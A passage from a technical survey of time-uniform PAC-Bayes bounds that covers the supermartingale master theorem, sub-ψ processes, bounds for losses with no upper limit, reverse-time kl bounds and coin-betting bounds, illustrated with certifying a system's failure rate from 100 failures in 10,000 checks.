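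For rare binary failures, the choice of $m_i$ hardly matters. The sum of squares is about 100 either way, and with the same allowance for a grid of 41 values the deviation is about 0.0071, which gives a certificate of 1.7%. So in this example, not knowing the variance barely loosens the certificate. The choice does matter for graded losses. If every loss lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the sum of squares is about 2,500 with $m_i=0$, but at most about 100 with the running average.

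In some problems, the analyst controls the source of the variance and can therefore bound it by design. In *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits*, Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011) studied an algorithm that picks one of $K$ options at random in each round and always gives each option a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. To compare options, they divide each observed reward by the probability of the option that produced it, and they show that the variance after $t$ rounds is at most $2t/\varepsilon$. This bound doesn't require estimating the variance, but it can be very loose. In their simulation with two options, the variance settled at about $0.66\times2Kt$. With the $\varepsilon$ they used, the bound after ten million rounds is more than 3,000 times as large as that variance. The section "Contextual bandits and judging a policy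 from logged decisions" describes the consequences.

Flynn and colleagues also list a bound by Wang and others for differences with no upper limit. Its variance term gives weight one third to the realised squares $D_i(\theta)^2$ and two thirds to the predictable variance. The bound does not require $\lambda\le1/B$, but the original difficulty remains for failure rates, because even the realised $D_i(\theta)$ contains the unknown conditional risk.

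### One sample size at a time

Like Catoni's bound, all of these theorems hold for a single $n$ fixed in advance. In Theorem 8, the grid's starting point also depends on $n$.

The bandit paper covers all sample sizes with one more union bound. Round $t$ gets an error probability of $\delta/(t(t+1))$, and these probabilities sum to $\delta$ over all $t$. This adds $2\log(t+1)$ alongside the KL term. At $t=10{,}000$ the added term is 18.4, more than the KL term and the confidence term combined. At the best $\lambda$, it raises the example's deviation from 0.0062 to 0.0096.

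This penalty is avoidable for a fixed $\lambda$. The proof of Bernstein's exponential inequality shows that each new factor has conditional mean at most 1, which is more than Theorem 7 uses. It follows that $\exp\{\lambda M_t(\theta)-(e-2)\lambda^2V_t(\theta)\}$ is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality can replace Markov's, as described in "The supermartingale recipe for bounds that hold at every sample size". The grid is harder to carry over because, as Chugg and colleagues note, Seldin and colleagues optimise $\lambda$ using a known sample size. An operator with no fixed end date therefore cannot copy the procedure exactly.

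## The supermartingale recipe for bounds that hold at every sample size

Many PAC-Bayes proofs, including the Bernstein proof, implicitly use a nonnegative supermartingale. Chugg and colleagues built on this observation to prove a single theorem that converts exponential supermartingales, one for each predictor, into a bound that holds for all posteriors and at all sample sizes.

### The master theorem

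Let $U_t(\theta)$ be a running score for predictor $\theta$. In most applications it is $\lambda$ times the amount by which the predictor's losses have fallen short of its conditional risks, minus a correction. Suppose that for every $\theta$ the process $e^{U_t(\theta)}$ is a supermartingale whose mean at the starting time $t_0$ is at most 1. Fix a prior $\nu$ and an error probability $\delta$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t\ge t_0$ and all $\rho$ at once,

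$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}U_t(\theta)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log\frac1\delta .$$

The proof has four steps.

1. **A supermartingale for each predictor.** By assumption, $\mathbb{E}[e^{U_t(\theta)}\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]\le e^{U_{t-1}(\theta)}$ for each $\theta$ separately.

2. **Averaging over the prior.** Let $\bar N_t=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\,e^{U_t(\theta)}$. Then
$$\mathbb{E}[\bar N_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{U_t(\theta)}\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}\right]\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\,e^{U_{t-1}(\theta)}=\bar N_{t-1},$$
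so the average is also a nonnegative supermartingale. The first equality swaps the average over predictors with the expectation over data. Tonelli's theorem permits the swap for nonnegative quantities, provided that $\nu$ does not depend on the data. The same swap at $t_0$ gives $\mathbb{E}\bar N_{t_0}\le1$.

3. **Change of measure.** The Donsker-Varadhan formula gives $\log\bar N_t=\sup_\rho\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}U_t(\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)\}$. This is a deterministic identity, so it holds at every $t$ and for every data sequence.

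4. **Ville's inequality.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, $\bar N_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ at every $t\ge t_0$. Whenever it does, the supremum over $\rho$ is below $\log(1/\delta)$, and moving the KL term to the right side gives the theorem.

Catoni's bound has the same proof, except that its last step uses Markov's inequality. The supermartingale bound holds with the stated probability for every time and every posterior simultaneously, so the operator may use a different posterior each evening, chosen from all the data so far.

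The theorem also applies to any process $P_t(\theta)$ that never exceeds $U_t(\theta)$, because replacing $U_t$ by something smaller only lowers the left side. The process $e^{P_t(\theta)}$ is then an e-process, meaning that its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1, but it need not be a supermartingale. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) prove the averaging step separately, showing that a prior-weighted mixture of e-processes is an e-process. However, they use the term only for processes that are themselves supermartingales.

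### Where a prior chosen from the data breaks the proof

A coin game illustrates the role of the prior. Suppose we toss a fair coin ten times, and let each predictor $\theta$ be one of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. Let $e^{U_t(\theta)}$ be the wealth, after $t$ tosses, of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets everything on each toss as $\theta$ predicts. After ten tosses, one gambler has £1,024 and the others have nothing.

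With a uniform prior fixed beforehand, the average wealth is exactly £1 after every toss. A posterior concentrated on the winner has a score of $\log1024=6.93$, but its KL term is also 6.93, which cancels this apparent skill. The inequality therefore holds by a margin of $\log(1/\delta)$.

A prior chosen after the tosses can put all its weight on the winner, which makes the KL term zero and the average wealth £1,024 with certainty. The proof fails at the swap in the averaging step, because the expectation over data cannot be moved inside an average over a prior that depends on the data.

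The prior $\nu$ may depend on the first $s$ observations if the score counts only later ones, as in ordinary sample splitting. The swap is then valid in every round after $s$, and the argument works for the score $U_t(\theta)-U_s(\theta)$.

Chugg and colleagues state a more flexible result that lets the analyst switch to a new prior at any stopping time. After $k$ switches, the term $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log((k+1)(k+2)/\delta)$. As printed, the theorem keeps the score from before the switch, and the coin game is a counterexample. Suppose the analyst switches after the tenth toss to a prior on the winner, and all betting then stops. With $\delta=0.05$, the theorem would limit the score minus the KL term to $\log(6/0.05)=4.8$, but the difference is always 6.93. The proof shows that each predictor's process has mean at most 1 at the switch, but the theorem requires this of the average under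 the new prior, which is false in this example. Restarting the scores at each switch repairs the result. "Certifying a system that is retrained on its own deployment data" discusses what an operator loses by restarting.

### Sub-ψ processes

The theorem needs a supply of suitable scores. Chugg and colleagues take theirs from a definition by Howard and colleagues. Let $S_t$ be a process to be bounded, let $V_t\ge0$ measure its accumulated spread, and let $\psi$ be a function on an interval $[0,\psi_{\max})$. The pair $(S_t,V_t)$ is a sub-$\psi$ process if for every $\lambda$ in that interval there is a supermartingale $L_t(\lambda)$, starting at no more than 1, with

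$$\exp\{\lambda S_t-\psi(\lambda)V_t\}\le L_t(\lambda)\qquad\text{for all }t .$$

The correction $\psi(\lambda)V_t$ is necessary because the exponential function is convex, so $e^{\lambda S_t}$ drifts upward even when $S_t$ is a martingale. If $S_t$ counts heads minus tails for a fair coin and $\lambda=1$, each toss multiplies the expected value of $e^{S_t}$ by $(e+e^{-1})/2=1.543$. Subtracting $\log1.543=0.434$ per toss from the exponent removes the drift exactly and leaves a martingale. The simpler correction $\lambda^2/2$ subtracts 0.5 per toss, so the process loses about 6% of its expected value each time. The bound is still valid but a little wider than necessary.

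For a family of sub-$\psi$ processes, one for each predictor, the master theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}S_t(\theta)\le\frac{\psi(\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}V_t(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

for all $t$ and $\rho$. To bound failure rates, take $S_t(\theta)=M_t(\theta)$, the sum of the differences $D_i(\theta)$ between conditional risk and loss. The table gives the correction for several kinds of loss, with $f_i$ short for the loss in round $i$ and $m_i$ for a predictable guess at it.

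| Condition on the loss | Correction subtracted from $\lambda M_t(\theta)$ | What the operator cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| In $[0,1]$ | $\lambda^2t/8$ | nothing |
| In $[0,1]$, with $\lambda\le1$ | $(e-2)\lambda^2V_t(\theta)$ | conditional variance |
| In $[0,1]$, with $\lambda<1$ | $a(\lambda)\sum_i(f_i-m_i)^2$ | nothing |
| Nonnegative, finite second moment | $\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_i\mathbb{E}[f_i^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]$ | conditional second moment |
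| Finite second moment | $\frac{\lambda^2}{6}\sum_i\left(D_i^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[D_i^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\right)$ | conditional risk and variance |

### Bounded losses and the Bernstein process

The correction $\lambda^2t/8$ comes from Hoeffding's lemma. Dividing by $\lambda t$ gives, for all $t$ and $\rho$,

$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\,\mu_i(\theta)\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\hat R_t(\theta)+\frac\lambda8+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}.$$

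With $\lambda=0.08$ this is Catoni's bound at 10,000 observations, and it gives the same 3% certificate as the first section's example. The inequality now also holds at every other sample size, with no increase in $\delta$. It is not equally tight at all of them, because the term $\lambda/8$ does not shrink as observations accumulate. The section "What validity at all sample sizes costs" discusses this limitation.

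The Bernstein correction turns Theorem 7 of Seldin and colleagues into a time-uniform bound. For a fixed $\lambda\in(0,1]$, the same inequality, with $t$ in place of $n$, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ simultaneously for all $t$ and all $\rho$. In the running example, with $\lambda=0.44$, the deviation at 10,000 checks is still 62.4 failures. The observed-squares correction in the table also gives a time-uniform bound, so if the operator fixes $\lambda$, she can have a certificate that holds at every sample size and doesn't depend on unknown variances.

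She may also vary $\lambda$ from round to round, choosing each $\lambda_i$ from earlier data. The bound then covers the weighted sum $\sum_i\lambda_iD_i(\theta)$. If every predictor's conditional risk is constant, dividing by $\sum_i\lambda_i$ gives a bound on the failure rate, and letting $\lambda_t$ fall like $1/\sqrt{t\log t}$ makes the margin shrink to zero. If the conditional risks change, the weighted sum no longer yields their plain average, a difficulty discussed in "What a certificate says when the data drift".

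The loss function may change too, provided it is predictable. For example, an operator may tighten her definition of a failure tomorrow because of what she saw today, but she must choose each day's definition before seeing that day's output.

### Losses with no upper limit

Suppose the operator wants to certify the average cost, in pounds, of her system's errors instead of their frequency. A cost has no natural upper limit, so neither Hoeffding's lemma nor the Bernstein correction applies. Haddouche and Guedj solved this problem in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses Through Supermartingales* (2023), at about the same time as Chugg and colleagues were working on their general theorem. An earlier version circulated as *PAC-Bayes with Unbounded Losses through Supermartingales* (2022).

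Their proof uses a supermartingale that Bernard Bercu and Abderrahmen Touati published in 2008. One can derive it from the inequality $e^{x-x^2/2}\le1+x+x^2/2$, which is true for every real $x$. Put $x=\lambda D_i(\theta)$ and take the expected value given the past. The linear term vanishes, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda D_i-\lambda^2D_i^2/2}\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}\right]\le1+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[D_i^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\le\exp\left\{\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[D_i^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\right\}.$$

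Hence

$$\exp\left\{\lambda M_t(\theta)-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^t\left(D_i(\theta)^2+\mathbb{E}[D_i(\theta)^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\right)\right\}$$

is a nonnegative supermartingale, and the rest of the recipe applies without change. It requires a finite conditional variance and a prior fixed before the data. It does not require independence or a bounded range.

The last row of the table shows the correction that Chugg and colleagues use, which has weights of 1/6 and 1/3 instead of 1/2 and 1/2. It follows in the same way from the sharper inequality $e^{x-x^2/6}\le1+x+x^2/3$. When the realised and expected squares are about equal, these weights halve the correction and reduce the margin at the best $\lambda$ by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

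Suppose 1% of outputs fail and a failure costs £100 on average, with a mean square of 40,000. The cost per output then averages £1, with a mean square of 400. After 10,000 checks, with a KL term of 10 and $\delta=0.05$, the margin at the best $\lambda$ is £1.44 with the weights of Haddouche and Guedj and £1.02 with the smaller ones. The operator could certify an average cost of about £2.

An even simpler correction works equally well for costs. Since costs are never negative, we can put $x=\lambda f_i$ in the inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for $x\ge0$. This gives the fourth row of the table, whose margin in the example is also about £1.02. A huge cost makes $D_i=\mu_i-f_i$ very negative, which is harmless in an upper bound on the risk, and $D_i$ can never exceed $\mu_i$. The Bercu-Touati process is useful when the differences can be large in both directions.

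Chugg and colleagues leave open the case of losses with infinite variance. Suitable supermartingales exist, but they do not lead to a closed formula for the risk.

### "No explicit assumption" on the data

In their summary of conditions, Chugg and colleagues list "no explicit assumption" on the data for nearly all of their supermartingale bounds. They add that the bounds instead require assumptions about the loss functions. The strength of these assumptions depends on the kind of loss.

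Suppose the operator who certifies costs faces one more risk, a one in 100 million chance that an output causes a loss of £1 billion. This adds £10 to the average cost and $10^{10}$ to the mean square. The chance that the event occurs in 10,000 outputs is about one in 10,000, so her log almost certainly looks the same as before. If she keeps using 400 as the mean square, she certifies about £2 when the true average is £11. If she knew the right mean square, her bound would be correct, but even at the best $\lambda$ the margin would be about £5,100. She cannot tell from her log whether the rare loss is possible. A bound on the conditional second moment is therefore a substantive assumption about the process that generates the data, even though it appears in the theorem as a condition on $f$.

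Losses in $[0,1]$ avoid this objection because the scoring rule guarantees the range. The observations may then depend on one another in any way, and an adversary may even choose each one after seeing the earlier ones. But the bound still covers only the rounds already logged. In the extreme case where the past determines whether the next output fails, the conditional risk equals the loss in every round, every $D_i$ is zero, and the certificate gives only the logged losses plus a margin. To draw any conclusion about future failures, the operator needs a further assumption connecting future rounds to past ones.

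### Why the kl bound does not fit

The kl bound for a constant failure rate $b$, which goes back to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, rests on the fact that $\exp\{t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_t\|b)\}$ has mean at most

$$\xi(t)=\sum_{k=0}^t\binom tk\left(\frac kt\right)^k\left(1-\frac kt\right)^{t-k}\le2\sqrt t .$$

The ratio $\exp\{t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_t\|b)\}/\xi(t)$ is not a supermartingale, so the master theorem does not apply to it. For example, suppose a fair coin lands heads once and tails once. The observed rate is 1/2, the divergence is zero and the ratio is $1/\xi(2)=0.400$. The third toss moves the observed rate to 1/3 or 2/3, and in both cases the ratio rises to 0.410, whereas the expected next value of a supermartingale is never above its current value.

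In the earlier processes, the losses enter the exponent through a sum, so each observation contributes a factor that the proof can control given the past. The exponential of a curved function of the average does not split into such factors. The other PAC-Bayes bounds built on convex functions of the observed and true risks have the same problem.

The quantity $\exp\{t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_t\|b)\}$ is the ratio of the tosses' probability under the bias that fits them best to their probability under $b$. Dividing by $\xi(t)$ turns the numerator into what coding theorists call the normalised maximum likelihood. Polson and colleagues prove that codes of this kind do not in general yield e-processes, because their normalising constant depends on the full sample size. Codes that predict each observation from the earlier ones do yield e-processes, and the wealth processes in "Coin-betting bounds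 built from wealth processes" use this sequential form to recover bounds of the kl type.

### Running time backwards

To handle convex functions in general, Chugg and colleagues run time backwards. If the operator knows that one of four checks failed but has forgotten which, the failure rate over the first three was 0 with probability 1/4 and 1/3 with probability 3/4. Its expected value is 1/4, the rate over all four. The observed rate is therefore a martingale when time runs backwards. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of it rises or stays the same on average in that direction, which makes the function a reverse submartingale.

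Ville's inequality has a counterpart for such processes. If $M_t$ is a nonnegative reverse submartingale, the probability that it reaches $1/\delta$ at any time from $n$ onwards is at most $\delta\,\mathbb{E}M_n$. The mean at time $n$ thus controls all later times. Combining this with the averaging and change-of-measure steps gives, for all $t\ge n$ and all $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_t(\theta)\|R(\theta))\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(\xi(n)/\delta)}{n}.$$

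At $t=n$ this is at least as strong as the fixed-time bound. But the denominator stays at $n$ however much data arrives later. To get a bound that improves, Chugg and colleagues divide time into epochs that start at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and apply the inequality afresh from the start of each. The epoch that starts at $2^k$ gets an error probability of $\delta/(1.645(k+1)^2)$, and these shares sum to $\delta$. With $\bar t$ for the largest power of 2 that does not exceed $t$, the result for all $t$ and $\rho$ is

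$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_t(\theta)\|R(\theta))\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(\xi(\bar t)/\delta)+\mathrm{IL}_t}{\bar t},\qquad \mathrm{IL}_t<2\log\log2t+1.3 .$$

The iterated-logarithm term $\mathrm{IL}_t$ is 5.8 at 10,000 observations and only 6.6 at a million. The lag between $\bar t$ and $t$ can loosen the bound more, because just before a new epoch the bound divides by about half the number of observations. Epochs that grow by a smaller factor reduce the lag but increase $\mathrm{IL}_t$. For 100 failures in 10,000 checks and a KL term of 10, the certificate rises from 1.73% for a fixed sample size to 1.96% for a bound that holds at every sample size.

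The step from four checks to three assumed that every order of the observations was equally likely. In general, this approach requires the same loss function in every round and exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed archive of outputs. If someone retrains the system halfway through the log, its outputs are usually not exchangeable, because the early and late ones have different distributions.

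The kl bound needs independent, identically distributed data, because the estimate $\xi(t)$ depends on it. Exchangeability alone gives a general inequality with the term $\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\varphi}$ for the chosen convex function $\varphi$, and this term can be large. For example, a coin toss at installation might decide whether a system fails 0% or 2% of the time. The system's outputs are exchangeable and its overall failure rate is 1%, but no single installation has a long-run failure rate near 1%. The general inequality still holds, but its margin never shrinks to zero.

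### Free parameters, slack and random times

The forward bounds above still require the analyst to choose $\lambda$ without seeing the data. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) raises this objection to an earlier set of anytime-valid bounds for losses with bounded moments. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) derive bounds without a free parameter for losses with heavier tails, and extend them to all sample sizes by a technique that works on any existing bound and needs no supermartingale. The union bound over sample sizes in Section 2 is equally general, and it adds a term that grows with the logarithm of $t$.

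Balsubramani (2026), in *Information on trajectories*, asks how much each step of such a proof gives away. He replaces the inequalities with identities for relative entropy on the space of whole data sequences. For the change-of-measure step, the identity is

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\,e^{U_t(\theta)}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}U_t(\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\rho_t^*),$$

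where $\rho_t^*$ reweights the prior by $e^{U_t(\theta)}$. The last term is what the PAC-Bayes bound discards. In the two-predictor example of the first section, the left side was 1.43 and equal weights gave 1. The missing 0.43 is the divergence of equal weights from the best posterior, which put 88% on one predictor. An operator cannot simply subtract this term from her certificate, because $\rho_t^*$ depends on the unknown conditional risks. It does explain why a posterior that stays near the prior gets a looser bound as evidence accumulates.

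Balsubramani also measures the "peeking penalty" for reading an e-process at a time that is not a stopping time, such as the moment of its highest value, which the reader can identify only afterwards. For a Gaussian test martingale read at its running maximum, the penalty exceeds $\log(1/0.05)=3.0$ within 197 steps and keeps growing.

Time-uniform certificates avoid this penalty because Ville's inequality holds at all times simultaneously. An operator who looks back in December and quotes the best evening of the year still has her $1-\delta$ guarantee for that evening. But she cannot validly treat that evening's value of $e^{U_t}$ as a variable with mean at most 1 and multiply it into later evidence.

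## Coin-betting bounds built from wealth processes

The processes in the supermartingale proofs behave like a gambler's wealth. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (Orabona and Jun, 2021) uses the gambler's actual wealth instead of an exponential approximation to it. The resulting bound needs no $\lambda$ and gives a time-uniform form of the kl bound without a reverse-time argument. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound to data-dependent posteriors.

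### Betting against a claimed failure rate

Take one frozen system with losses $f_1,f_2,\dots$ in $[0,1]$, and suppose someone claims that its expected loss is $m$. A bettor who doubts the claim starts with £1. Before each check she chooses a number $\beta_i$ using only earlier results, and the check multiplies her wealth by $1+\beta_i(f_i-m)$. After $t$ checks she has

$$W_t(m)=\prod_{i=1}^t\left(1+\beta_i(f_i-m)\right).$$

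The bettor gains when the loss exceeds $m$ if $\beta_i$ is positive, and when it falls below $m$ if $\beta_i$ is negative. She cannot borrow, so $\beta_i$ must lie between $-1/(1-m)$ and $1/m$. If the claim is true, $f_i-m$ has mean zero given the past, so each factor $1+\beta_i(f_i-m)$ has conditional mean 1 and her wealth is a nonnegative martingale.

Suppose a bettor starts with £1, tests the claim that a system fails 2% of the time, and always uses $\beta=-0.5$. Each success multiplies her wealth by 1.01 and each failure by 0.51. If the claim is true, the expected factor is $0.98\times1.01+0.02\times0.51=1$, so by Ville's inequality her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. If the system fails 100 times in 10,000 checks, she has about £35 trillion, far more than £20, and the operator can safely reject the claim.

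A confidence sequence comes from playing one such game for every $m$ between 0 and 1. Only the game at the true rate has to be fair. In that game, the wealth stays below $1/\delta$ forever with probability at least $1-\delta$, so with at least that probability the set of all $m$ with $W_t(m)<1/\delta$ contains the true rate at every sample size $t$ simultaneously. This needs no union bound over $m$, because only the game at the true rate can produce an error.

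The earlier exponential processes are lower bounds on this wealth. The observed-squares correction relies on the inequality $e^{-\lambda x-a(\lambda)x^2}\le1-\lambda x$, whose right side is a betting factor with $x=f_i-m$ and $\beta=-\lambda$. Using the betting factor directly avoids the loss from this inequality.

### The best bet in hindsight

The bettor still has to choose her stakes. A change of variable makes the choice easier to understand. Let $q=m+\beta m(1-m)$, which runs from 0 to 1 as $\beta$ runs over its allowed range. Then

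$$1+\beta(f-m)=q\,\frac{f}{m}+(1-q)\,\frac{1-f}{1-m}.$$

When the loss is 0 or 1, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by $q/m$ after a failure and by $(1-q)/(1-m)$ after a success. So $q$ is the bettor's estimate of the failure rate, and her wealth is the ratio of the data's probability under $q$ to its probability under $m$.

After $k$ failures in $t$ checks, the best constant estimate is the observed rate $\hat p=k/t$, and the largest log-wealth that any constant bet could have reached is

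$$\log W_t^*(m)=k\log\frac{\hat p}{m}+(t-k)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-m}=t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p\|m).$$

The logarithm is concave, so for graded losses each factor's logarithm is at least $f\log\frac qm+(1-f)\log\frac{1-q}{1-m}$. Summing over the checks and choosing the best $q$ gives $\log W^*_t(m)\ge t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p\|m)$. Any upper bound on the best log-wealth is therefore at least as strong as a kl bound with the same right side.

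Ville's inequality doesn't apply to $W_t^*$, because nobody could have known the best constant bet in advance. It does apply to any strategy that chooses its stakes from past data. The regret of a strategy is the gap between $\log W_t^*$ and the strategy's own log-wealth. If the regret is never more than $\log G_t$ on any data sequence, then $W_t^*\le G_tW_t$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$,

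$$\log W_t^*(m)\le\log G_t+\log\frac1\delta\qquad\text{at the true rate }m .$$

The strategy's stakes do not appear in this inequality, so the operator only has to compute the best constant bet from her log and add a known regret bound. She does not run the strategy, and could not run it in the game that matters, because that would require knowing the true rate.

### The universal portfolio

The strategy with the required guarantee comes from the information theorist Thomas Cover's work on investment. The bettor divides her £1 among infinitely many accounts, one for each $q$ in $[0,1]$, with density $1/(\pi\sqrt{q(1-q)})$. Each account uses its own $q$ forever. For losses of 0 or 1, her total wealth is

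$$W_t(m)=\frac{\Gamma(k+\frac12)\,\Gamma(t-k+\frac12)}{\pi\,\Gamma(t+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{m^k(1-m)^{t-k}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The best account alone would have grown by a factor of $\hat p^k(1-\hat p)^{t-k}/(m^k(1-m)^{t-k})$. The ratio of that factor to her total does not depend on $m$. It is largest when every check fails or none does, and its value is then

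$$G_t=\frac{\sqrt\pi\,\Gamma(t+1)}{\Gamma(t+\frac12)}\approx\sqrt{\pi t}.$$

The same $G_t$ works for graded losses. Expanding the product of $t$ two-term factors gives a sum of terms $q^j(1-q)^{t-j}$ with nonnegative coefficients. The average of each term over the accounts is at least $1/G_t$ times the term's maximum over $q$, so the average of the sum is at least $1/G_t$ times the sum's maximum.

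At 10,000 checks $G_t$ is 177, so the regret is at most 5.2 on the log scale. With 100 failures the actual ratio is 125, which is 4.8 on the log scale. Orabona and Jun report a result of Cover and Erik Ordentlich that no strategy can improve the worst-case guarantee by more than $\log\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.92. They also note that the portfolio's final wealth does not depend on the order of the observations.

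The bound is informative even after one check. If the first output is not a failure, then $\hat p=0$, $\mathrm{kl}(0\|m)=-\log(1-m)$ and $G_1=2$, which gives $m\le1-\delta/2$, or 97.5% at $\delta=0.05$. An exact binomial interval for a single observation has an upper end of 95%, but it is valid only at that sample size.

These formulas also give a time-uniform kl bound that runs forwards in time. The quantity $e^{t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p\|m)}/\xi(t)$ is not a supermartingale, but replacing $\xi(t)$ with the somewhat larger $G_t$ gives a quantity that never exceeds the portfolio's wealth, which is a martingale when $m$ is the true rate. At 10,000 checks, $G_t$ is 177, compared with 126 for $\xi(t)$.

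### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Now let there be many predictors. Write $R(\theta)$ for the expected loss of predictor $\theta$, assumed constant over time, and let

$$\psi_t^*(\theta)=\max_{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^t\log\left(1+\beta\left(f(Z_i,\theta)-R(\theta)\right)\right)$$

be the best constant bettor's log-wealth in the game at the true risk. The theorem of Jang and colleagues states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$ and all $\rho$ at once,

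$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\,\psi_t^*(\theta)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log G_t+\log\frac1\delta .$$

To prove the theorem, let $W_t(\theta)$ be the universal portfolio's wealth in the game for $\theta$. Each $W_t(\theta)$ is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, so we can apply the master theorem with $U_t(\theta)=\log W_t(\theta)$. This bounds $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\log W_t(\theta)$ by $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(1/\delta)$. The regret guarantee gives $\psi_t^*(\theta)\le\log W_t(\theta)+\log G_t$ for every $\theta$ and every data sequence. Averaging this inequality over $\rho$ and substituting the first bound proves the theorem. Chugg and colleagues list it as a corollary of their framework.

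Because the maximum over $\beta$ is inside the average over predictors, the bound uses the best stake for each predictor, whereas the grid of $\lambda$ values allowed only one value for the whole posterior. The regret term still appears only once, however many predictors there are.

Jang and colleagues state the result for independent, identically distributed data, but their proof requires only that each predictor's conditional mean be the same in every round, as Orabona and Jun assume.

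### One hundred failures in 10,000 checks

For losses of 0 or 1, the theorem and the convexity of kl give

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\hat R_t(\theta)\,\middle\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log G_t+\log(1/\delta)}{t}.$$

Suppose a system fails 100 of 10,000 checks and $\delta=0.05$. If the system is frozen, the KL term is zero, the numerator is $5.18+3.00=8.17$, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.46%. A KL term of 10 raises the numerator to 18.17 and the bound to 1.72%. The fixed-time Chernoff bound for one system, $\mathrm{kl}(\hat p\|R)\le\log(1/\delta)/n$, gives 1.26%.

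| Bound | KL term | Valid at | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff | 0 | 10,000 checks only | 1.26% |
| Betting | 0 | every sample size | 1.46% |
| kl bound for a constant failure rate | 10 | 10,000 checks only | 1.73% |
| Betting | 10 | every sample size | 1.72% |
| kl bound with time run backwards | 10 | every sample size | 1.96% |

With a KL term of 10, the time-uniform betting bound is no looser than the fixed-time kl bound, because the fixed-time theorem contains the term $\log(2\sqrt n)$ and the universal portfolio's $\log\sqrt{\pi n}$ is slightly smaller. For a single frozen system, the Chernoff bound has no such term, so the betting bound is looser by 0.2 percentage points.

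Even for the frozen system, the extra 0.2 points come from the regret term, which covers the case where the operator can't name a target sample size, and not from looking every evening. If the bettor instead fixes, for each claim $m$, the one stake that works best at 10,000 checks, her certificate at 10,000 checks is 1.26%, the Chernoff figure. By Ville's inequality, her certificates at all other sample sizes are also valid, though looser. The next section, "What validity at all sample sizes costs", deals with how small the regret term can be.

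### Recovering older bounds by weakening the logarithm

Jang and colleagues derive several well-known PAC-Bayes bounds from their theorem by replacing $\log(1+x)$ with a lower bound. Here $C$ denotes the right side of the theorem, which is 18.17 in the example.

The weakest version uses $\log(1+x)\ge x-x^2$, which holds for $x\ge-0.68$. Each predictor's best log-wealth is then at least $t(\hat R_t-R)^2/4$, and averaging gives

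$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\hat R_t(\theta)\right|\le2\sqrt{C/t}.$$

This has the form of David McAllester's original PAC-Bayes bound. In the example the margin is 8.5 percentage points, so the certificate is 9.5%. The kl inequality of the previous subsection, which has the form of Andreas Maurer's bound, gives 1.72%.

An empirical Bernstein bound follows from $\log(1+\beta x)\ge\beta x-a(|\beta|)x^2$, where $a$ is the function from the observed-squares correction. With $\hat V$ for the sample variance averaged over the posterior, the margin is about

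$$\sqrt{\frac{2C\hat V}{t}}+\frac{2C}{t},$$

and the published version, whose denominators are slightly smaller, gives a certificate of 1.97%. The proof in the preprint of Jang and colleagues contains a step that goes the wrong way. It replaces the average over predictors of the squared gap $(R-\hat R_t)^2$ by the square of the average gap, which is smaller, in a place where only a larger quantity is allowed. The repair is short. The kl form of the theorem and Pinsker's inequality show that the average squared gap is at most $C/(2t)$, and with this substitution the stated bound still follows.

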